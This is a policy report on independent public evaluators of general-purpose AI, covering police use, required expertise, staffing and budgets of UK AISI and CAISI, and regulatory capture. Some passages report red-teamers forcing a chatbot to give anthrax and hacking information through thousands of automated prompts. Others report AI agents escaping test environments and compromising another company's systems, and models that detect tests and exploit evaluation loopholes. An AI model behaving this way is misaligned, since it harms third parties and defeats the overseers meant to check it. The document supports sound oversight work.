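# Independent public bodies for evaluating general-purpose AI: expertise, independence, enforcement and transparency

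## The case for a public evaluator of general-purpose AI, and its four requirements

A public evaluator of AI is a body that a state sets up to test what AI systems can do, how they fail, and whether they are fit for their intended use. Governments began to create such bodies in 2023, mainly to examine the large models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most can test a model and report on it, but very few can act on what they find. Researchers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have and whom it needs to be independent of.

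Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police forces should not use general-purpose AI in operations until a new independent body has produced the evidence to justify it. They want that body to pool scarce expertise, to be independent of vendors, police and government, to have regulatory authority, and to work in the open. They focus on policing but expect the same problem across public services.

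Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as matching two faces, while general-purpose AI can take on many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction. It defines evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after it goes into use. An audit checks whether a system or an organisation complies with an existing standard, and for general-purpose AI there often isn't one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 21 provisions on safety testing in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills it reviewed. The great majority named the test but did not specify the threshold, the benchmark or what would count as failing.

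### Four jobs

People who call for "an AI evaluator" tend to conflate four jobs: writing standards, running tests, judging what the results mean for a given use, and deciding whether that use may go ahead. One body could do all four, but usually doesn't.

In England and Wales, for example, the College of Policing writes the professional standards for policing, according to the UK government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). A laboratory inside Police.AI, a new national centre, tests AI tools and gives forces its assessment. The chief officer of each force then decides what to buy and use, informed but not bound by that assessment.

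UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced models, has an even smaller share of these jobs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it tests to run but ruled out its designating any system as "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions. The jobs are usually split in this way. Of the eleven jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Relins and Birks's proposal is unusual in large part because it would put all four jobs in a single institution.

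### Why narrow tools come with evidence

The argument starts from four properties that recur in AI safety guidance: accuracy, bias, explainability (whether anyone can find out what drove an output) and accountability (who answers for a decision that the output informed). Relins and Birks observe that developers building a narrow tool almost inevitably do much of the work needed to address these properties.

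The developer has to define the task, collect examples labelled with the right answer, and train the model to reduce the gap between its outputs and those labels, so building the tool produces a measure of error. Anyone with the data can then break that error down by ethnicity, sex or age to measure bias. Developers can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the output. Because the output is small (a score, a match or a category), it is fairly easy to say where the tool's contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins. Building these systems also takes labelled data, money and specialists, so few reach the field and auditors have some chance of keeping up.

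With a general-purpose model, the deploying organisation can skip all of this work. The developer trained the model on billions of documents to capture the statistical structure of language, without any police task in mind. The organisation specifies the task later in a prompt, so it can create a new application by writing a new prompt, and nobody has to define a right answer.

Open-ended prose may have no single correct answer. Writers can put the same facts in many acceptable ways, and they can also build a bad argument from true statements or leave out what matters. Even where a mechanical check exists, it can make the model look better than it is. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed their automated tests were often still unfit for use. Bias can also appear in the wording, as when a model describes one group as "aggressive" and another as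 "distressed". The model's explanations are not much help, because it will write a plausible reason for anything, and experiments have found that the stated reason often isn't what produced the output. The prose is also persuasive. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

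Police guidance usually calls for expert evaluation and human review. Relins and Birks think neither works for general-purpose AI. Experts need criteria, methods and earlier findings, and the field hasn't agreed on any for general-purpose AI in policing. Human review works for a risk score because an officer can compare the score with information the model didn't have. But to check a summary, the officer has to go back to the documents, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Reserving scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses doesn't solve the problem either, because a supervisor may later rely on a summary that someone made for convenience.

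So testing becomes optional, and a force does it only once the tool already works, if at all. A force that wants to test properly has to do original research on a model that the vendor may revise next month, and the results may not carry over to a neighbouring force. It makes little sense for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales to attempt that alone. The same problem applies to products with specialised interfaces, since Relins and Birks count a product as general-purpose AI if a general model performs any step inside it.

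### A face matcher and a safeguarding file

UK police can use Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, to compare a still image, such as one from CCTV, with the images in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test that version for this use. Each search has a right answer, since the person in the picture either is or isn't in the database, so NPL could count the mistakes.

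The important figure is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. Quinn, reporting for the news site DIGIT, gives it as 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In a thousand such searches, that is less than one false match for white subjects and about 55 for Black subjects.

This result is alarming, but police and regulators can act on it. A chief officer can require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, insist on a second check, or stop using the software. The data protection regulator pressed the Home Office for "urgent clarity". Buyers can sometimes use test results to compare products. NPL tested Corsight's Apollo 4, a live facial recognition system, with the same method and dataset as in its 2023 test of a rival, NEC's NeoFace, according to *Accuracy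 and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

The case also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the Cognitec software was already running on the national database when NPL tested it. Narrow design makes a tool's bias measurable, but it doesn't oblige the police to measure that bias before they use the tool. Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI in criminal justice has had its failures. Their claim holds up better in the more modest form that a laboratory can measure a narrow tool's bias if someone has it tested.

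Suppose an officer gives a general-purpose model a safeguarding file, the record on a child or adult who may be at risk of harm, and asks for a one-page summary. The file holds three years of visits, calls and school reports, including a nurse's note about bruising. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits the note. To calculate an error rate, someone would first have to decide which omissions matter, and that depends on what the reader will use the summary for. A supervisor deciding whether to escalate the case needs to know about the bruising, but an administrator routing the file to the right team may not.

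Researchers have started to measure parts of this. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compares AI summaries of case notes about men and about women. The Gemma model gave men's health problems more prominence and described them more bluntly, writing, for example, that a man "is disabled" but a woman "has health needs". Llama 3, another openly available model, showed no difference on the study's metrics. Relins and Birks therefore go too far when they write that statistical comparison cannot capture bias in free text. But this measurement took a research project, covered one kind of document, and found a difference in only one of two models that a buyer might think interchangeable. A police force using a third model, or the next version of Gemma, learns little from the study about its own tool.

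Organisations that adopt these tools seldom examine them that closely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools. Almost all of them reported meaningful benefits, but Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* adds that the authorities' own evaluations focused on efficiency and not on the people receiving care. Parker (2026), of the institute, warns in *Scribe and prejudice* that the consequences can be serious when staff don't review the outputs properly. Although social work isn't policing, both often handle records about the same child.

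### The pause, and the body that could end it

Relins and Birks conclude that police should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are evaluation methods for specific police tasks and enough findings to describe how the models behave on those tasks. Until then, forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job, and face matching would continue despite its faults.

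Someone then has to do the research and say when there is enough. Relins and Birks give that role to a new body and set four requirements for it.

A public evaluator needs concentrated technical expertise because few people can design a sound test of a general-purpose model, tell a real finding from an artefact of the test, and work out what the finding means for a particular police task. These people are now scattered across police forces, vendors, advisory boards and university groups, most of which cannot check a vendor's claims. A single lasting institution could attract them and let their knowledge accumulate.

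The next requirement is independence, because nearly everyone involved in the decision wants the system approved. Vendors want sales, police forces have productivity targets and have already spent money, and ministers have made promises that depend on the savings. Unless someone can refuse approval, Relins and Birks expect evaluation to become a performance that "safety-washes" choices made on other grounds. They therefore want the evaluator to be independent of the police and the government as well as the companies, which is stricter than the usual test.

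Regulatory authority means the power to decide which applications forces may use and under what conditions. If the body can only advise, busy forces can work around its advice. The body must also keep this power after approving an application, because a vendor's update can change how the model behaves, and approval of one version does not show that the next is acceptable.

The other requirements make transparency necessary, because a body that concentrates expertise may become the only one able to judge its own work. Relins and Birks want it to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists, civil society and outside police professionals to scrutinize them. They also argue on democratic grounds that the police exercise coercive power on the public's behalf, so the public should be able to examine the decisions behind the tools.

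If any one of the four requirements is missing, the others work badly. An expert body without authority can produce good reports, but forces are free to ignore them. If a body has authority but lacks expertise, its rulings rely on whatever the vendor has supplied. Authority also makes capture, meaning influence that biases an evaluator towards those it should judge, more valuable, because a company gains far more from a friendly licensing body than from a friendly adviser. Transparency and expertise conflict somewhat, since publication is only a check if outsiders can follow the work, and a body that hires most of the available specialists leaves fewer outside who can.

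Relins and Birks accept that no jurisdiction has an institution like this. They point to partial precedents, including the EU's AI Act, which treats law enforcement uses of AI as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before deployment, and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's regulators.

### Objections to the premise

Existing regulators might be able to do the job. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on sector regulators as the British approach, which is attractive because these bodies know their fields and already hold legal powers. Relins and Birks reply that the work is already spread across existing bodies, and that this is the problem. Their reply is a good one for police forces and advisory boards, but weaker for a regulator with its own powers, such as the one that challenged the Home Office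 over face matching. But that regulator was acting on NPL's measurements, which suggests that a sector regulator can judge and decide as long as somebody competent does the testing.

Schwab and colleagues give another reason for central testing. A model acquires its capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them, but they may not be visible from any single application. A health regulator and a police regulator could examine the same model and each see only part of what it can do. This argument is in some tension with Relins and Birks's proposal for a body that would regulate general-purpose AI in one sector. The remaining disagreement is only about where the testing expertise should sit and whether the people who test should also decide.

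A harder objection, with considerable evidence behind it, is that evaluation methods are too immature to regulate by. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become more difficult because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that current practice in testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) overstates how precise and valid the results are, and that this becomes a governance failure once officials rely on them for safety certification. It cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a vendor could win approval with a high score on a test that no longer separates good systems from bad ones.

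The law does not fill the gap either. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds little guidance beyond that wording. Medicine and aviation are the usual models for strong regulators, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

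Relins and Birks agree with most of this. They want a pause because the methods are immature, and they would make developing those methods the body's first task. They reject the argument that all AI is uncertain and that procedures can manage the uncertainty, because a face matcher has an error rate and a record of known failures, while a generated summary has neither. They call the standard for ending the pause "concrete and achievable", but it doesn't yet seem concrete, since they name no task, error level or type of study that would be enough. Elsewhere they trace the failures to the architecture of the models, which better tests would not change. If accuracy has no settled meaning for open-ended text, the body will have to choose one for each task, and its choice will be partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Immature methods are a reason not to make an evaluator answer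 yes or no on a timetable, but they are not a reason to go without an evaluator.

The pause would also make some people wait longer for justice while officers review evidence, and Relins and Birks do not estimate how much longer. At the launch of Police.AI in June 2026, ministers spoke of freeing the equivalent of 3,000 officers. Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* gives 2028 as the date for that saving. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which AI processed 800 hours of footage in three hours and an early guilty plea followed. Fraud investigators face over four million documents in an average case, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, which sets out plans to legislate for AI in evidence review.

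Those benefits should be discounted, but it is unclear by how much. The hours saved are a forecast by the department paying for the tools, and the kidnapping case is an anecdote. The government has not said how much of the saving depends on general-purpose models, and the pause would not affect the rest. On 25 November 2026 the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into, among other things, whether new police technologies are delivering what their sponsors intended (*New inquiry*, 2026).

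Relins and Birks accept that the potential gains are real, but argue that the order of events matters, because once a force has spent the money, retrained its staff and promised the savings, it will find it very hard to withdraw a tool, whatever the evidence later shows. The government's timetable lends them some support. The government plans to pilot AI for summarising and disclosing evidence in up to ten forces over 2026–27, and has already announced that all forces will get the tools in 2027. Still, the pilots could also produce evidence, and a pause that stopped closely supervised trials on live cases would block the findings that are supposed to end the pause.

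### The bodies that exist

Four public bodies now do some part of this work.

- UK AISI is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which tests advanced AI models.
- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
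- Police.AI, which the government writes as PoliceAI, is the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales.

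## Pooling scarce expertise in one body

The argument for pooling expertise depends on how hard evaluation is. If an ordinary police IT department could evaluate a general-purpose model, police forces wouldn't need a central team to do it.

### What an evaluation takes

The evaluator first has to design a test that measures what it is supposed to measure, which is more like designing an exam or a clinical trial than writing software. Suppose it wants to know whether a model can safely summarise safeguarding files. Counting false statements in 500 summaries would be simple, but it would miss an omission like the nurse's note about bruising. A better test might be to plant one important detail in each file and count how many summaries include it. Someone then has to check that the planted details resemble those in real files, since a model could catch an obvious one and still miss a hint in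 a nurse's shorthand.

The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. In a 2026 budget proposal for CAISI, the American think tank IFP points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that makes the model perform best. Testing a model's safeguards also takes persistence. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four UK AISI specialists asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, so a tester who gave up after one hour might have reported that the safeguards worked.

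Evaluators also need to know the field in which a model will be used. According to *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning engineers can run benchmarks, but attacking a model to test it also takes subject experts, such as biologists or security specialists, and studying its effects on society takes social scientists. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job openings included posts in separate teams for cyber, chemistry and biology, human influence, and alignment. A body evaluating AI for the police would need staff who have prepared evidence for disclosure or supervised safeguarding cases.

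Secure computing is needed to keep test questions secret, because a model trained on them will score too well, and to contain the model during testing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), speaking as AI minister, told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, in some cases reaching real systems outside the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all reported incidents. UK AISI had deliberately given its test environment internet access. Narayan thought that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which suggests that these teams lacked ordinary security engineering more than AI research.

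Finally, the evaluator has to distinguish real findings from artefacts of the test. IFP describes staff reading hundreds of pages of a model's working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. The summer's incidents show how hard this can be. In some of the tests, the task was impossible as set, or the operators had told the model it was in a simulation and it kept treating the real internet as part of the simulation. A reader of those transcripts has to decide how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from a badly built test.

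Few people can do even two or three of these things well. Stein and colleagues used pay as a rough gauge of scarcity and found that deep learning engineers earned average salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024, more than any other occupation they compared. They also say the expertise is concentrated in private companies. People can best learn it there because developers have the models, the computing power and the records of how they trained each system. UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The Star.

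A police evaluator might find hiring somewhat easier than UK AISI does. UK AISI tries to find out what a model could do at its best in the hands of a determined attacker, which requires the skills that developers pay most for. Relins and Birks's questions are more about how often a tool leaves out something important when a busy officer uses it normally. Answering them takes more test design and knowledge of policing, and less skill at pushing a model to its limits. The evaluator would still need some people who understand the models well, because a vendor's engineers will contest any finding that could lose them a contract.

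### Staff, budgets and pay

UK AISI and CAISI recruit from much the same pool of experts but have very different budgets. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI's own figures come from its *About* page, and dollar equivalents use The Star's exchange rate.

| Body | Measure | Figure | Source and date |
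| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | More than 100 | AI Security Institute, June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Yearly funding | £66m (about $88m) | AI Security Institute, June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Top pay below senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) | The Star, May 2026 |
| CAISI | Total staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Transformer, July 2026 |
| CAISI | Yearly funding | About $15m | IFP, spring 2026 |
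| CAISI | Top of the ordinary federal pay scale | $195,200 | IFP, 2025 scale |

The Star reports that UK AISI has "roughly 100 employees", but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. CAISI's $15m consists of a $10m appropriation and half of a $10m loan spread over two years, so a third of it is temporary. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, a ratio it considers typical of UK AISI and of METR, another evaluation organisation. That makes about 86% to 91% of staff technical, excluding policy staff.

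The comparison leaves out the EU AI Office. Stein and colleagues do give a European figure, a hiring round for 50 posts, but those posts were in the Commission directorate that supervises large online platforms under a different law.

The two pay ceilings are almost identical, so pay does not explain why the British body is so much larger. Both are far below what developers offer. The Star reports that many of UK AISI's staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who left a $2m package for the top British salary would earn about 90% less. Both governments can pay a few people more. UK AISI's limit doesn't apply to senior leaders, and IFP notes that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can use special pay authorities for senior researchers.

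CAISI's total budget probably constrains it more than the pay scale does. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15m would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn, and over £15m to give in grants.

Transformer offers some evidence that the difference shows in the results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This evidence is limited, because developers decide what goes into those documents and could have left out problems that CAISI reported.

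American proposals for a larger budget vary widely. The administration requested $27m for the 2027 financial year. IFP estimates that a minimal centre able to run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models would cost $26m, and that doing everything the government's AI Action Plan sets out for CAISI would cost at least $84m. Representative Jay Obernolte said in January 2026 that the centre needed close to $100m a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A bill he drafted with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100m, but a House spending ceiling limited a separate bill to $20m. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850m a year to match the share of the British government's budget that goes to UK AISI. That figure compares the two governments' effort, but a bigger country doesn't need ten times as many people to test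 the same model.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for UK AISI in October. This sum can't be added to the yearly £66m unless we know how many years it covers.

### How many people would be enough

Stein and colleagues made two estimates of how many people a public body would need in an economy with an AI industry the size of America's. For the first, they looked at US regulators in other industries, counted the staff who inspect or certify, and scaled the number by revenue:

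staff needed = (auditing staff ÷ revenue of the regulated industry) × revenue of the AI industry

They put the AI industry's US revenue at $25bn, a 2024 figure. In aviation, about 1,820 people audit an industry that earns $63bn, or roughly 29 people per billion dollars. At the same ratio, AI would need a little over 720 auditors, which they report as a range of 600 to 900.

| US regime | Auditing staff | Scaled to a $25bn industry |
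| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings, radio devices, accounting | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

The number of auditing staff a body needs depends almost entirely on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues scored industries from 1 to 3 on features such as the possible harm to outsiders and the cost of checking a company's claims. Accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. They gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the gap between those two scores. They concluded that a body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, but this holds only if AI's risks and market concentration stay high. The largest figure in the table is also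 the least reliable, because it comes from dividing a few dozen people by a market of about $0.36bn, a size they estimated by splitting a global total into assumed equal parts.

The second estimate started from the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to audit one model. An automated benchmark needs one to three people for a week. Within one to three years, if the risks proved critical, four other jobs would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: having experts attack the model, eliciting dangerous tendencies, studying how people interact with the model, and assessing its wider effects. Together, these come to 40 to 400 person-months per model. At ten models a year, that is 33 to 333 people working full time, which overlaps with the first estimate but is too wide a range to plan a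 budget around.

The authors call their figures a simplistic first estimate, and revenue does seem a poor measure of how much work auditors would have. If the same few companies sold twice as much of the same models, the formula would double the number of auditors, even though there would be no more models to test.

The survey's horizon runs to 2027, so the larger teams it anticipated should be about due. Since 2024, models have also become able to work alone for much longer. Narayan cites UK AISI testing which found that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows about twelvefold in eighteen months. Longer tasks take longer to build and leave longer transcripts to check. But evaluators now automate some of their work, as the team with the anthrax prompts did, so the number of people needed per test may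 have risen or fallen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown from just over 30 technical staff, according to an older page from the institute, to more than 100 in June 2026. DSIT, the science department that houses it, reports that it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its staffing is now roughly at the bottom of Stein and colleagues' range, but it concentrates on severe risks. Testing everyday public-service uses as well would take more people.

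### Five specialists in every force, or fifty in one team

Rough arithmetic shows the appeal of pooling. If each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales hired five specialists, they would need 215 people, around twice the technical staff of UK AISI. Each team would still be very small, with one person each for test design, elicitation, field knowledge, secure computing and checking results, and no one to review anyone's work or cover for somebody who leaves. Most forces would probably fail to fill the posts, and those that succeeded would often be testing the same model as their neighbours.

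A shared team of 50 would use fewer than a quarter as many people. It could put ten on each part of the work or run several evaluations at once. A test it designed for one force would be available to the other 42.

However, the shared team would know much less about each force. Forces may use different record systems, templates and abbreviations. One might send AI summaries to a supervisor who decides whether to escalate a case, while another uses them only to route files. A central team working from standardised files could approve a tool that then fails on one force's handwritten notes, or could miss that officers there have stopped opening the original documents. With 50 people for 43 forces, it couldn't keep someone in each force to spot such problems.

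A mixed arrangement would recover some of this knowledge with a moderate increase in staff. Adding one local evaluator in each force to the central 50 makes 93 people, fewer than half of 215. The local evaluators wouldn't have to be machine-learning specialists. They would assemble realistic local files, run the central team's tests on them, watch how officers use the tool and report anything odd. UK AISI already publishes Inspect, its evaluation software, for outside researchers to use, so sharing a test kit is practical. But the local evaluators would work for the forces that want the tool, and might need protection when reporting problems.

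### The risks of relying on one team

A team that hires from a small pool will tend to share that pool's assumptions. In June 2026, UK AISI's chief technology officer was a former OpenAI team leader, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. Governments want these people because they know how developers build and test models.

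There is little sign that this background makes them lenient, since The Star reports that UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The bias is more likely to appear in what they choose to test. Much of UK AISI's research list covers cyberattacks, misuse and models that evade control, which developers' safety teams also worry about. A team with the same background might be slow to think of testing for an error such as a missing line in a social worker's file. Agreement between evaluators and developers is also weaker evidence than it looks if they learned their methods in the same places. The same caution applies when UK AISI and CAISI reach the same result, because they have an agreement to share research and testing.

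A single team is also a single point of failure. When UK AISI detected an incident of its own, it stopped all relevant activity, investigated, and then began tightening internet access, monitoring and containment, according to Narayan. That response was sensible, but if UK AISI had been the only body able to approve police tools, it would have delayed every force awaiting a decision. If one body did all the testing, a flawed test of case summaries would also mislead 43 forces at once. Separate teams would probably make more mistakes in total, but they would make different ones, and two forces that disagreed about a product would have a reason to re-examine it.

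Hiring is slow, partly for good reasons. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical posts submit a written statement, complete one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. But some roles need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and ten or more for the highest level. A specialist arriving from California could therefore start work but be barred from the most sensitive projects for years.

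Staff also leave, and some at UK AISI call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies going back. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist in June 2026 and its "former" chief scientist by November. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Neither change shows anyone leaving for a developer. There is a clearer case outside the institute. In a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, once the Prime Minister's AI adviser, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research funder. Rules on outside interests and later jobs can limit such conflicts of interest, but they don't replace the knowledge lost when someone leaves, and strict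 rules may put off applicants who expect to return to industry.

### Ways to widen the pool

Secondments are the quickest way to fill gaps in expertise. IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and outside institutions to help CAISI through 2026 and early 2027, but considers this too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal centre. Staff from developers bring current knowledge of the models but also reinforce the shared outlook. Police officers, social workers and academic statisticians would bring expertise the central team is most likely to lack, and a police officer who returned to their force after a year could become its local evaluator.

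Secondments only move existing specialists around. Wallich, interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, argues that both the field and government capacity have to grow faster. Scholarships that pay for postgraduate training in exchange for a few years of public service could help, though the first recruits would take years to arrive. IFP favours a foundation attached to NIST that could fund large fellowship programmes with money from philanthropy and industry. Industry money would create a conflict of interest for a body that tests industry's products.

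Better career paths would keep staff longer, so the body would have to recruit fewer people. A team of 50 has to replace 25 people a year if staff stay for two years on average, but only ten if they stay for five. Governments can't match developers' pay, so they would have to offer other benefits. UK AISI offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship products. Senior technical grades that don't require managing people would probably help too, since good evaluators may otherwise have to stop evaluating to get promoted.

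Universities and regional partners can supply extra people and challenge the central team's findings. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance so that the public body can call on them when several new models arrive together. Licensed private firms could add capacity in a similar way. For those challenges to be useful, some of these partners need the freedom to choose their own questions and to repeat the central team's tests. IFP's budget for CAISI sets contracts and grants at a tenth of the cost of staff and overheads. For a team of 50, that would pay for roughly five outside people, enough to repeat a few evaluations a year. The central team shouldn't choose which evaluations they repeat.

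## Independence from vendors: who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even an expert evaluator can produce lenient findings if the company it tests can reward or punish it, as AI developers often can. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which the leading developers either invite outside evaluators in or commission and pay them, and set the terms in both cases. A public evaluator avoids some of this pressure because vendors aren't its customers, but the industry can still influence it in ways that don't involve money.

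### Where the idea of capture comes from

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicted a common view in the mid-twentieth century that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few firms gain a lot from this, while the cost to each member of the public is usually too small to be worth opposing. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now closely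 identified with the idea.

On this account, a captured regulator can still be strict. A large AI developer might lobby for an expensive approval process because it can afford the expense, which would ruin a small rival.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how capture could happen inside a government. In the model, a firm knows how cheaply it could operate, but the legislature doesn't and relies on an agency that sometimes finds out. The agency can pass on its evidence or claim that it found nothing, but it can't invent evidence. A firm that could operate cheaply will pay the agency to stay silent, because the legislature would otherwise pay the firm less. An interest group in the model has more power when it wants the legislature to stay uninformed. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what such groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's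 decisions.

AI evaluators are open to the same kind of influence, because a team that stops looking early can truthfully report that it found no serious flaw.

Lefebvre and Martimort argue in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures* that the scope for capture depends on whether the interest group and the agency share information, and that legislators should adjust the agency's discretion accordingly. Capture may also occur without a deal. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggested in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cited that claim in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and tested how far better incentives could overcome such ties. AI evaluators share an outlook with developers, which raises the same concern.

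### How a vendor can influence an evaluator

The most direct way for a vendor to influence an evaluation is to choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of securities from one credit rating agency would go to another. In a market like that, lenient evaluators win more work, so nobody has to ask for a favourable report. A vendor can also choose when to be evaluated. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

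Payment threatens an evaluator's independence most when it depends on the verdict or when the evaluator also sells other services. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Rating agencies have other business too. In 2015 Moody's took in $2.3bn from ratings and $1.2bn, about a third of the total, from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. An AI evaluator would face the same conflict of interest if it found weaknesses in a company's safeguards and then sold the company help with fixing them.

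Even a flat fee gives the evaluator a reason to please a client that may hire it again next year. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors are small, which makes it dangerous for them to depend on any one developer.

Developers' control of information affects public evaluators as much as private ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In July and August 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to more visits than first planned, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the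 relevant infrastructure data. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything, but the investigators had to base their conclusions on what it provided.

A company can influence a regulator with the prospect of a job, much as it could with a bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a firm may prefer jobs to bribes, since it can openly hire regulators who were lenient and others will see it do so. Laffont and Tirole (1988) cite testimony from a former US assistant secretary of defence, who warned that an officer who was too hard on contractors might damage his chances of a second career. AI evaluators have more reason than most officials to consider their job prospects in industry, because public salaries lag so far behind developers' pay.

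Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators hired from AI companies may still hold shares in those companies that they can't sell for some time. Someone with $2m in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5%. That is more than half the highest salary UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders.

### When leniency pays

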